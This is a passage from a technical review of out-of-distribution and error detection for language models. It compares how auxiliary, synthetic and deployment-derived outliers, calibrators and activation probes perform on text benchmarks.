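Hofmann and colleagues warn that the auxiliary data shape the boundary between ID and OOD, so the boundary may be in the wrong place if the outliers met in use differ from the auxiliary ones. They also warn that a model that does well on a few test sets may not detect outliers in general, because most plausible OOD inputs remain untested. Their two experiments support both warnings. A reader who saw only the summarisation results would conclude that auxiliary outliers nearly solve the problem.

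### One labelled example per class

The best-known evidence that a few outliers are enough comes from images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a pretrained image model on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's embeddings, with one output for each ID class and one for each outlier class. The probability that an image is ID is the sum of the probabilities of the 100 ID classes. Because outliers were scarce, the researchers repeated each one during training until the classes were balanced. With one outlier per class and 500 images per ID class, each outlier appears 500 times.

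Without labelled outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.962. One labelled image per outlier class, ten images in all, raised it to 0.987, and ten per class raised it to 0.995. A hundred per class added only another 0.002.

These gains also depended on good embeddings. Without fine-tuning on the ID data, one outlier per class gave an AUROC of 0.887 and ten gave 0.957. The fine-tuned model scored slightly above 0.957 with no outliers, so training on the ID classes helped more than the first hundred labelled outliers.

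The experiment is an easy case because the training and test outliers belong to the same classes. If the embeddings cluster by class, one labelled truck is enough for the classifier to roughly locate the others. Ten images cover every kind of outlier in the test, so the experiment measures only how many examples of each known kind the classifier needs, whereas operators usually have trouble with kinds that nobody has labelled.

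Fort and colleagues also tested DNA sequences from bacteria, where ten labelled examples per outlier class raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86. The outliers were classes of bacteria discovered after 2016, and the labelled examples came from those same classes, so a laboratory in 2016 couldn't have collected them. A stricter test would have taken the labelled examples from the dataset's outlier classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 and kept the later classes for testing.

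Labelled outliers helped less in an image experiment where they covered only some kinds of outlier. *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) trained Deep SAD on photos of clothing, with labelled anomalies from only two of the anomalous classes. With one normal class, the average AUROC was 0.877 without labelled anomalies, 0.881 when they made up 1% of the training set and 0.904 when they made up 10%. Results varied by about 0.05 between runs, so the gain at 1% is negligible. With three normal classes, the gain at 1% was larger, from 0.783 to 0.835. The data and model also differ from Fort and colleagues', so incomplete coverage may be only part of the reason for the smaller gains.

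Few-shot results on text also need to be checked for whether the labelled anomalies come from the same class as the test anomalies. *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites studies in which a handful of labelled anomalies worked clearly better than none. In its own tasks, the anomalies are a dataset's minority class, cut to about 3% of the training data, so the labelled examples belong to the same class as the anomalies to be detected, as in Fort and colleagues' experiment.

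### Choosing informative outliers

A classifier learns very little from most outliers in a large random sample. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an outlier's log odds has a size of 1 − g(x), where g(x) is the classifier's probability that the input is an outlier. The size is therefore 0.01 when g(x) is 0.99, and fifty times larger when g(x) is 0.5. *DOS* (2023), a method for image classifiers, addresses the problem of uninformative outliers by selecting a diverse subset instead of sampling at random.

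Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, found that training on sentences made of randomly chosen words, an extreme case of outliers far from the ID data, did not improve detection, perhaps because such sentences contain no useful meaning. Real text that is far from the ID data can also fail to help. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments on CLINC150, training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers slightly lowered BERT's AUROC, while using altered versions of the ID queries raised it. This is fairly direct evidence that closeness to the ID data matters for text, although the two sets of outliers also differed in style and in how they were made.

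Choosing the closest outliers can mislabel ID texts as OOD. Some texts in a web crawl are effectively ID, and a method that searches the crawl for hard examples will find these first. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, describe the same problem with artificial outliers, some of which coincide with supported intents. They replace the label "OOD" with a soft one, such as 70% OOD and 30% "transfer money". They estimate the soft labels by assuming that texts with similar embeddings should have similar labels. The method improved detection on all three of their benchmarks.

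The evidence on variety comes mainly from images. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, found that detectors trained on auxiliary outliers still struggled with unknown outliers when the auxiliary set wasn't diverse enough. They increased its variety by mixing outliers together. The coverage argument above applies equally to text, but none of the text experiments described here tested it cleanly by holding the number of outliers fixed while varying how many topics or sources they came from.

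### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

Another way to get relevant outliers is to collect them where they occur. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, note that outliers collected in advance may not match those in use, while a deployed system receives the right kind almost for free. The difficulty is that they arrive unlabelled and mixed with ID inputs. If a share π of the inputs are outliers, the density of the mixture is

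p_mix(x) = (1 − π) p(x) + π q(x)

Now suppose we train a classifier to separate known ID data from this mixture, as if all of the mixture were OOD. With unlimited data, it learns the ratio

p_mix(x) / p(x) = (1 − π) + π q(x)/p(x)

This ratio increases with q(x)/p(x), so the classifier ranks inputs exactly as if it had trained on clean outliers. But the signal is much weaker. If 1% of inputs are outliers, an input that is 100 times more common among outliers than in the ID data has a ratio of 1.99, while an input that is never an outlier has a ratio of 0.99. With clean outliers, these ratios would be 100 and 0. The classifier therefore needs far more data to tell the two inputs apart.

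Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Intent Detection Considering Multi-Turn Dialogue Contexts*, used unlabelled dialogues to improve OOD detection. They first trained a classifier with an extra OOD class on labelled in-distribution dialogues and artificial outliers. They then ran it on the unlabelled dialogues and used those it classified as OOD as training outliers. On STAR, a dataset of customer-service conversations with 150 intents, this raised the F1 score for outliers from 21.5% to 54.8%. A classifier trained with all the true labels reached 64.5%, so the unlabelled data provided more than three-quarters of the benefit of labelling everything.

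They also varied the amount of unlabelled data on a smaller version of STAR, with these results:

| Share of the unlabelled data used | F1 score for outliers |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| 25% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 30.1% |
| 75% | 37.8% |
| 100% | 46.8% |

Using a quarter of the data worked no better than using none, and the score was still rising steeply when all of it was used. So a small unlabelled sample may be useless even when a larger one from the same source would help a lot.

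However, the conditions were favourable. The unlabelled pool came from STAR's training set and contained all of its outliers but only 30% of its ID examples, so outliers were more common than in the original data. They were also the same kinds of outliers as in the test set. Assuming such a match is more reasonable for deployment data than for outliers collected in advance, because next month's unsupported requests will often resemble this month's. The assumption fails when users start making new kinds of requests.

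The mixture argument also assumes that the normal part of the incoming data matches the ID training data. If real users phrase supported requests differently from the training examples, the classifier learns to flag the phrasing. This may have contributed to the poor results with the Bixby user logs described earlier. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the incoming data into ID inputs, inputs with a background shift and inputs with a semantic shift. The detector should flag only the inputs with a semantic shift, while the task classifier learns to handle those with a background shift.

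People can help to separate these parts, and *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) lets them label a fixed number of the incoming inputs. If 1% of inputs are outliers, labelling 500 at random will find about five. In the earlier example of a detector whose flags were right 14% of the time, labelling 500 flagged inputs would find about 70. But the detector already catches all 70 of those outliers, so training on them alone would bring back the selection bias. The operator therefore also has to label some inputs that the detector accepted, even though most of them will be normal.

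## Made and borrowed outliers

A developer with no labelled outliers can alter ID texts, mix their embeddings, treat some ID classes as unknown, borrow text from elsewhere, or ask a language model to write examples. Lang and colleagues call for such methods because they avoid the cost and selection bias of labelled outliers. But any method of making outliers relies on a guess about what real ones will look like, and a wrong guess reintroduces the bias. Most methods also have settings, which researchers often choose using real outliers.

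We can compare the recipes using a request to a banking assistant, "Please transfer fifty dollars to my savings account", which has the intent "transfer money".

### Altering the words

One approach is to remove the words that identify the class. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) finds these words using a fine-tuned classifier's attention scores, which show how much weight each word gets in the text's embedding. The method masks the word with the highest score, then the next, measuring the text's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class after each step. It stops when this distance exceeds the largest distance in the ID training data. In the banking request, this might remove "transfer" and "savings". Random words then fill the gaps during training, giving something like "Please lantern fifty dollars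 to my orbit account".

Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier with these pseudo-outliers as an additional class. They use a contrastive loss, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes embeddings of different classes apart. The OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROCs for RoBERTa, and its middle column shows results for training with the contrastive loss on ID classes only.

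| ID data | Outliers | Ordinary training | Contrastive loss, no outliers | Contrastive loss, pseudo-outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 50 queries per intent | Out-of-scope queries | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp reviews | 0.646 | 0.902 | 0.928 |
| Yelp reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
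| IMDB film reviews | Reviews edited to reverse the sentiment | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.612 |

Most of the large gain on film reviews came from the contrastive loss, which needs no outliers. The pseudo-outliers reduced the share of Yelp reviews accepted at the usual threshold from 60% to 37%, but they added almost nothing on CLINC150.

The pseudo-outliers were meant to be closer to the ID data than any real outlier. For film reviews, they were farther from the ID data than the Yelp reviews were, with an average squared distance of about 3,250 compared with 2,220. They still helped, so the method doesn't depend on the pseudo-outliers being closer than real ones.

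Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin (2022), in *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models*, do almost the reverse. Their method, POORE, keeps the words with high attention scores and randomly masks the rest. The banking request might become "___ transfer ___ ___ ___ ___ savings ___". They start with a classifier that is already trained and fine-tune it for one more epoch, with a loss that rewards distance between the embedding f(x) of each ID text and the embedding f(x̃) of its masked copy:

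L = task loss + λ₁ × (loss for predicting masked keywords) − λ₂ × (average of ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖)

The two methods rest on opposite assumptions about future outliers. Kim and colleagues' pseudo-outliers keep the phrasing of ID texts but not their content, so they resemble "Please send fifty invitations to my wedding guests". POORE removes the context and leaves the keywords, which produces outliers closer to "Can my ex-wife transfer my savings?", a legal question that sounds like a supported request. A banking assistant will receive both kinds, and the developer can't tell from the ID data which will be more common.

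### Mixing embeddings and borrowing sentences

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection via Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, combine near outliers made from ID embeddings with far outliers borrowed from other datasets. They train as follows:

1. BERT turns each ID query into a vector h of 768 numbers.
2. To make a near outlier, they pick two queries from different intents and mix their vectors: h_out = θ h₁ + (1 − θ) h₂, with θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
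3. For far outliers, they sample from about half a million sentences in SQuAD 2.0 (a question-answering dataset), Yelp and IMDB, and encode them with BERT.
4. A small network with two hidden layers reads the vectors and assigns each to one of the K intents or to class K+1. It trains together with BERT on ordinary cross-entropy. Each batch has roughly one borrowed sentence and four mixed vectors for every ID query.
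5. In use, the system rejects a query if class K+1 is the most likely.

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding puts "transfer money" at (1, 0) and "check balance" at (0, 1). With θ = 0.3, mixing gives (0.3, 0.7), a point between the two intents that need not correspond to any sentence. Mixing can only produce points between ID vectors, so it cannot reach an outlier at (−2, −2), but borrowed sentences can cover such regions.

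Zhan and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. They used 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as ID data and held out the rest as outliers. For CLINC150, they also added all 1,200 out-of-scope queries to the test set. The table gives the method's F1 scores for outliers, averaged over ten runs, alongside those of the best of five ID-only detectors that also used BERT.

| Dataset | Best rival, 25% of classes known | Zhan and colleagues, 25% | Best rival, 75% known | Zhan and colleagues, 75% |
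|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (150 intents) | 83.0% | 92.4% | 83.1% | 86.3% |
| StackOverflow (20 classes of programming questions) | 66.1% | 74.9% | 62.3% | 65.4% |
| Banking (77 intents) | 62.5% | 80.1% | 56.9% | 60.7% |
| M-CID-EN (16 intents about Covid-19) | 56.3% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 69.0% |

The F1 score is misleading when only 25% of classes are known. About 80% of the CLINC150 test queries are outliers in that setting, so a system that rejected every query would score 89%, more than any of the rival methods. With 75% of classes known, rejecting every query would score only 58%. The smaller gains in the last two columns are therefore better evidence that the method works than the larger gains at 25%.

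The researchers also trained with each kind of outlier alone on CLINC150. These are the F1 scores for outliers:

| Classes known | Mixed vectors only | Borrowed sentences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87.8% | 36.9% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 85.0% | 28.8% | 90.3% |
| 75% | 80.4% | 48.3% | 86.3% |

Mixed vectors account for most of the gain, but borrowed sentences add about five points. This fits the test, whose outliers are mostly requests with held-out intents. Those requests resemble the ones with known intents far more than film reviews do. The larger number of mixed vectors could also have helped by making the classifier more likely to reject inputs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gain from borrowed sentences stayed much smaller when Zhan and colleagues varied the number of those sentences. Without AUROCs, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better ranking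 and how much from a better cut-off.

The source of the borrowed sentences hardly mattered. Overall accuracy on CLINC150 changed by about one point at most when they came from Banking or StackOverflow instead.

Too many mixed vectors can reduce accuracy. On Banking, with 100 ID queries per batch, accuracy changed little over a wide range of mixed-vector counts but dropped sharply at 5,000. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures fall inside a known class. The imbalance itself may be a simpler cause. With 50 mixed vectors for every ID query, the ideal classifier multiplies the density ratio by at least 50, so it rejects many supported requests.

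*DROID* (2025) reuses both kinds of outlier and tunes how many of each to include, from 50 to 4,000 borrowed sentences and from 50 to 16,000 mixed vectors. A developer can't determine these numbers from the ID data and needs some test of detection to choose them.

### Leaving out a class

ID classes can also stand in for unknown ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *kFolden*, train one model per class, and each model treats a different class as unknown. The model that leaves out "transfer money" learns to classify all other requests, but on "Please transfer fifty dollars to my savings account" it has to spread its probability evenly. Its loss is

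L = cross-entropy on the K − 1 visible classes + γ × KL(prediction, uniform) on the class left out

At test time, Li and colleagues average the predictions of all K models, giving each model's missing class a probability of zero. With four classes and ideal models, three of the models give an ID text's correct class a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, so the average is 0.75. For an outlier, every model gives 1/3 to each of its visible classes, so each of the four classes averages 0.25.

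Real models fall far short of this, and much of the benefit comes from averaging several models. Li and colleagues compared kFolden with an ensemble of the same number of ordinary RoBERTa classifiers. On six of their benchmarks, kFolden's AUROC differed from the ensemble's by between −0.0004 and +0.0076. The method also needs one model per class, so an assistant with 150 intents would need 150 models. Kim and colleagues point out that it can't handle two classes, because each model would have only one class left to predict.

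A related method requires fewer resources and changes the list of options instead of the model. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3.1-8B to choose among three intents or answer "out of scope". To make an out-of-scope example, it pairs an ordinary request with three wrong intents. For instance, the transfer request might come with "play music", "set alarm" and "book flight", so the right answer is "out of scope". The method needs only five requests per intent.

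These examples may be too easy because the wrong intents are chosen at random. In actual use, the three options are a classifier's best guesses and will often be close to the request. A model trained on random options could therefore learn to reject only when the options are plainly unrelated.

### Expanding a few real outliers

*GOLD* (Chen and Yu, 2021) starts with a few real, labelled outliers, equal in number to 1% of the ID training set, and makes more like them. Suppose one outlier for the banking assistant is "Do you know if it will rain on Friday?". *GOLD* searches other datasets for similar sentences and finds "Will it rain that day?". It creates a candidate by replacing something the user said in the labelled conversation with this sentence. *GOLD* then runs three ID-only detectors on the candidate and adds it to the training outliers if at least two classify it as OOD. It repeats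 this process until it has 24 new outliers for each original.

Chen and Yu used three dialogue datasets: STAR, FLOW (conversations with a calendar assistant) and ROSTD (single commands, with outliers written by people). Sundararaman and colleagues later tested POORE on the same splits, so the results can be compared, though the two groups trained their models separately. The table gives AUROCs. The first two rows come from Sundararaman and colleagues and the last two from Chen and Yu.

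| Training outliers | STAR | FLOW | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.769 | 0.731 | 0.995 |
| ID texts with masked context (POORE) | 0.811 | 0.741 | 0.995 |
| Labelled outliers equal to 1% of the ID data, plus altered copies (*GOLD*) | 0.868 | 0.802 | 0.999 |
| All labelled outliers | 0.987 | 0.893 | 1.000 |

On STAR and FLOW, detection improves with the amount of real outlier data, and the gap between *GOLD* and training on all the labels is still wide. POORE's gain on FLOW is doubtful, because at the threshold that catches 90% of outliers, its false alarm rate was 69%, against 64% for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

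The clearest evidence that *GOLD* depends on labels comes from a test with fewer of them. Chen and Yu halved the number of labelled outliers and doubled the copies of each, which kept the number of artificial outliers the same. On STAR, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.39 to 0.20. (The table is headed AUROC, but its values match the paper's precision-recall results.) STAR has about 22,000 ID training examples, so this test removed roughly 110 real outliers while keeping thousands of artificial ones.

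When *GOLD* chose sentences at random instead of by similarity, its AUROC on STAR was 0.853, only slightly below the 0.868 in the table. The vote mattered more than how sentences were chosen, particularly on STAR, because some of the borrowed questions were about things the assistant could do.

### Outliers written by a language model

A language model can write fluent outliers on any subject a developer thinks of. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. For near outliers, they gave the model ID examples and asked for texts of a different kind. For far outliers, they had it write a few examples from a description and then more like them. They removed invalid texts, repetitive texts and texts of unsuitable length, and then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to sort inputs into two ID classes and an OOD class.

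The two main in-distribution (ID) datasets were Civil Comments, which has comments from news sites labelled toxic or not, and a part of BeaverTails that has prompts and responses labelled acceptable or unethical. The table gives FPR95, which here is the share of outliers accepted. The detectors in the last column were trained on real outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers.

| ID data | Outliers | Best of four ID-only scores | Written outliers | Real outliers |
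|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Programming problems (MBPP) | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| BeaverTails | Programming problems (MBPP) | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
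| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Written outliers worked much better than ID-only scores everywhere. They worked as well as real outliers when the shift was obvious, but clearly worse on near outliers. For sexual content, drugs and weapons, written outliers lowered accuracy on the ID task from 83.5% to 68.9%, while real outliers lowered it to 73.5%.

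In a ninth test, a detector built on a reward model (a model that scores chatbot answers) separated chat from reasoning tasks with 94.8% accuracy when trained on generated outliers and 95.2% when trained on real ones. Detection of near outliers was somewhat worse when a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, generated the training outliers. The detector then accepted 18.8% of ToxiGen statements instead of 12.7%.

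Abbas and colleagues describe their method as free of external OOD data. This is true of the training texts, but the prompts used to generate them describe the test sets. The researchers asked for film reviews to prepare for SST-2 and for implicitly toxic texts about minority groups to prepare for ToxiGen. The prompt for maths problems told the model to put the final answer after four hash marks, as GSM8K does. The BeaverTails detector takes responses as well as prompts as input, so it could have identified the maths problems by this mark alone.

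The results therefore show how detection performs when a developer knows what kinds of outliers to expect and lacks only examples of them. That can be useful to a bank that doesn't yet offer mortgages but knows customers will ask about them, since it can have a model write a thousand such questions. But the table gives little evidence about outliers that nobody thought to describe.

One of the paper's experiments comes closer to testing this. A detector trained on written stand-ins for ToxiGen and GSM8K accepted none of the programming problems in MBPP at the same threshold, though no prompt had asked for code. The detector did transfer, but to an easy case, since programming problems look more like maths problems than like news comments.

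### Real outliers in the tuning

A method can train without real outliers and still use them to choose its settings. AP-OOD's "zero outlier" results, described earlier, relied on settings chosen with a sample of web text. Chen and Yu say that detectors without training outliers typically have some real ones for choosing thresholds and other settings. The table shows where real outliers, or knowledge of them, could have entered each of the main studies.

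| Study | Choices made | Role of real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | When to stop masking | None: the rule uses ID distances only |
| Zhan and colleagues | Temperature; ratio of outliers to ID queries | None in validation, which had only known classes; basis for the ratio not stated |
| Li and colleagues | Loss weight γ; temperature in one version | Used to choose the temperature; unclear for γ |
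| Sundararaman and colleagues | Loss weight λ₂ for each dataset | Not stated; the development sets contain real outliers |
| Chen and Yu | Labelled outliers; sources of borrowed text | Used in training and in choosing a source |
| Abbas and colleagues | Prompts | None in the written training texts; the prompts describe the test outliers |

Kim and colleagues have the strongest grounds for saying that their method needs no labelled shift data. They also used the best values for each test pair when rival methods had adjustable settings, which makes their results more convincing.

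POORE is harder to judge. Sundararaman and colleagues searched weights from 0.00001 to 100 and chose 1 for STAR, 0.01 for FLOW and 0.00001 for ROSTD. ID accuracy alone can show when a weight is too high, but not which weight detects outliers best. If they used the outliers in the development sets to choose, they had information that a developer without labeled outliers wouldn't have.

Such help is much weaker than training on the same outliers. Choosing one of eight weights conveys at most three bits, while a thousand labelled texts can teach a detector to recognise unsupported requests. But three bits can be enough to reject a recipe based on a wrong guess about the shift, as the tiny weight for ROSTD almost does. The published score then reflects a guess that someone has already checked against the right kind of outlier.

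*GOLD* shows that this can happen without any formal tuning. Chen and Yu noticed that many of the outliers in the validation data were questions the assistant couldn't answer, so they added a collection of Quora questions to their sources. That collection became the most consistent single source across the three datasets. Adding it was a sensible choice, but one that depended on having seen real outliers.

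Developers who have class labels can avoid the problem by holding out a few ID classes and choosing the settings that detect them best. This uses no real outliers but assumes that future outliers will resemble new classes of the same kind. In a banking assistant, those settings would be better at detecting a request for an unsupported type of loan than a pasted recipe.

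## Detectors trained on the model's mistakes

A detector can predict whether the model's answer will be wrong instead of whether the input comes from a new source. The two targets differ because models get many unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions and between 18% and 48% of the questions in five other datasets. A system that refused every question from the other datasets would lose those correct answers and still answer 19% of new SQuAD questions incorrectly.

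The training labels for such a detector are easy to define. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers and marks each answer right or wrong, so nobody has to decide what counts as OOD. But the labels apply only to that model, so a new version needs new labels.

### Abstention and coverage

In selective prediction, a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk is zero at 40% coverage, 33% at 60%, 25% at 80% and 40% at full coverage. A smaller area under the curve means the confidence scores rank the answers better.

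The ideal confidence score is the probability of a correct answer given z, which stands for everything the detector can see. If g(z) is the probability that the input is an outlier, then

P(correct | z) = (1 − g(z)) P(correct | z, ID) + g(z) P(correct | z, OOD)

An OOD detector estimates only g(z). Its ranking would be ideal if the model had the same accuracy on all ID inputs and a single, lower accuracy on all outliers.

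Kamath and colleagues' accuracies let us calculate how much this assumption reduces the share of questions a model can answer at a given accuracy. Their test sets were half SQuAD questions and half questions from another dataset. With a perfect OOD detector, the model would answer all the SQuAD questions first and then choose among the others at random. It could answer about 51% of questions at 80% accuracy, but it could not reach 90% accuracy because it gets only 81% of SQuAD questions right. With a perfect error detector, it could answer 75% of questions at 80% accuracy.

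### A calibrator for question answering

The question-answering model was BERT, which picks its answer from the words of a given passage. The error detector, called a calibrator, was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and BERT's five highest answer probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a "known" outlier dataset, then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 questions from a different, "unknown" outlier dataset. The five outlier datasets give 20 pairings of known and unknown, and the table shows averages over these pairings.

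| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detector with the calibrator's features and training inputs | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Model's own highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, after also training the model on 2,000 known outliers | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known outliers | 56.1% | 29.4% |
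| Perfect error detector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The first row compares the two targets most directly, because the OOD detector and the calibrator were both random forests and differed only in their labels. The OOD detector did worse than the model's own probability. Part of its deficit must come from failing to recognise the unknown dataset, since a perfect OOD detector would have reached 51%, but even that is below the calibrator's 56.1%.

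Most of the calibrator's gain in coverage came from training on SQuAD alone, which added 5.4 percentage points. Replacing half of that training data with known outliers added another 2.4. By area under the risk-coverage curve, the full calibrator closed only 19% of the gap between the model's own probability and a perfect ranking. At 80% accuracy, an untrained method covered slightly more questions than the full calibrator. It averaged the model's probabilities over 30 runs, each randomly switching off different parts of the network, and reached 57.5% coverage with 30 times the computation. A calibrator that used these averaged probabilities reached 60.0%.

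The calibrator helps mainly because the same probability corresponds to different accuracies on different datasets. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on outliers, so a single threshold on the probability rejects too many SQuAD answers. At 80% accuracy, the calibrator answered roughly 76% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 59% for a threshold on the model's own probability, while both methods answered a little over a third of the outliers. The calibrator had almost no advantage when the test questions came entirely from SQuAD or entirely from outliers.

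The calibrator beat the model's own probability on all 20 pairings, by more when the known and unknown datasets were similar. The gains were largest when TriviaQA was paired with SearchQA, which also uses snippets from web pages as passages. Training on NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, improved results on both. No known dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Passage length may explain some of this pattern. It varies a lot between datasets, and removing it from the calibrator's inputs lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%, so the calibrator may use it partly to recognise the type of source.

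Some of the calibrator's apparent errors were errors in the labels. Kamath and colleagues read 100 TriviaQA answers that were marked wrong but had high confidence from the calibrator, and 62% were acceptable answers that didn't exactly match the reference. Among HotpotQA answers that were right but had low confidence, 65% were the only plausible candidate in the passage, so the model may have guessed.

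If a developer has examples of the actual shift, it is better to train the question-answering model on them than to train a calibrator. With 2,000 questions from the test dataset, training the model and using its own probability as the confidence score gave the better risk-coverage curve.

### Selective generation

A summary or translation is seldom simply right or wrong, so the equivalent task is to predict its quality and withhold the worst outputs. Ren and colleagues call this selective generation. They found that perplexity, the obvious predictor, becomes less informative as inputs shift. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The τ between perplexity and human ratings of summaries was 0.256 on BBC articles but 0.068 on chat dialogues.

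They therefore combined perplexity with relative Mahalanobis distance, one of the OOD scores described earlier. The simpler method adds the two percentile ranks. An output at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets a score of 120, and the system withholds the outputs with the highest scores. The other method fits a linear regression to automatic quality scores for 10% of the data. The table gives τ with human ratings for summaries and with BLEURT for translations.

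| Predictor of quality | Summaries, ID | Summaries, all | Translations, ID | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |

The distance barely predicts which BBC summaries are good, but it helps a lot once other sources are mixed in. Much of its value must therefore come from separating sources the summariser handles well from those it handles badly. The regression was trained on examples from the same sources it was tested on, but it did no better overall than adding ranks, which needs no quality labels.

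As the system used the combined score to withhold more translations, it withheld those of the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and kept the legal translations as long as the ID ones. This is the right order if the aim is quality, because the legal translations were the model's best.

### Probes for factual errors

Most recent work on error prediction trains probes on a language model's activations. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions without giving them a passage to consult, and had GPT-4o mark the answers right or wrong. They then trained a small transformer to predict these marks from the activations in one intermediate layer. When it uses only activations from the question, it can run while the model is still writing, so the system can send questions likely to be answered wrongly to a stronger model without delay. Adding activations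 from the answer makes the predictions more accurate, but the transformer then can't run until the answer is finished.

To test transfer, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on others, using layer 19 of Qwen 2.5 7B throughout. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Most cross-dataset AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the probe used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. They conclude that developers can use one detector on varied queries without retraining it.

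That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Three of the four datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions) consist of questions with short factual answers, so much of the test is of transfer between similar tasks. The cross-dataset results also lack a comparison with methods that need no training. One such method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. On the same model and datasets, it had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81, within the range of the transferred question-only probe. The probe needs much less compute to run, but it may not be more accurate on a new dataset.

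Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can detect missing knowledge but not faulty reasoning or false beliefs the model learned from its training data. Their abstention example is also hard to interpret. They report that rejecting the 40% of TriviaQA questions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 85.7% to 95.6%, but by their own counts of right and wrong answers, the model's accuracy on that dataset was 56.7%.

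### Similar tasks transfer, different tasks mostly don't

Other studies have found much weaker transfer. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained sparse linear probes on individual neurons in five models, using about 1,000 questions from each of six domains. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained random forests on the activations at the last token of the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used the simplest of the three probes. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and, separately, for the rest, then scored new questions along the line between the two averages. The table compares AUROCs. Ha and Vo's are from their short-answer tests on Llama 2 7B.

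| Study | Tasks | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatnagar and colleagues, question only | Three factual datasets and one multiple-choice exam | 0.82–0.87 | Mostly 0.72–0.88 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | From trivia to other facts and simple sums | 0.73–0.83 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | From trivia to mathematical word problems | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.60 |
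| Ha and Vo | Trivia, reading comprehension and common sense | 0.78–0.80 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Trivia, law, finance, science, morality and code | 0.78 on average | 0.56 on average |

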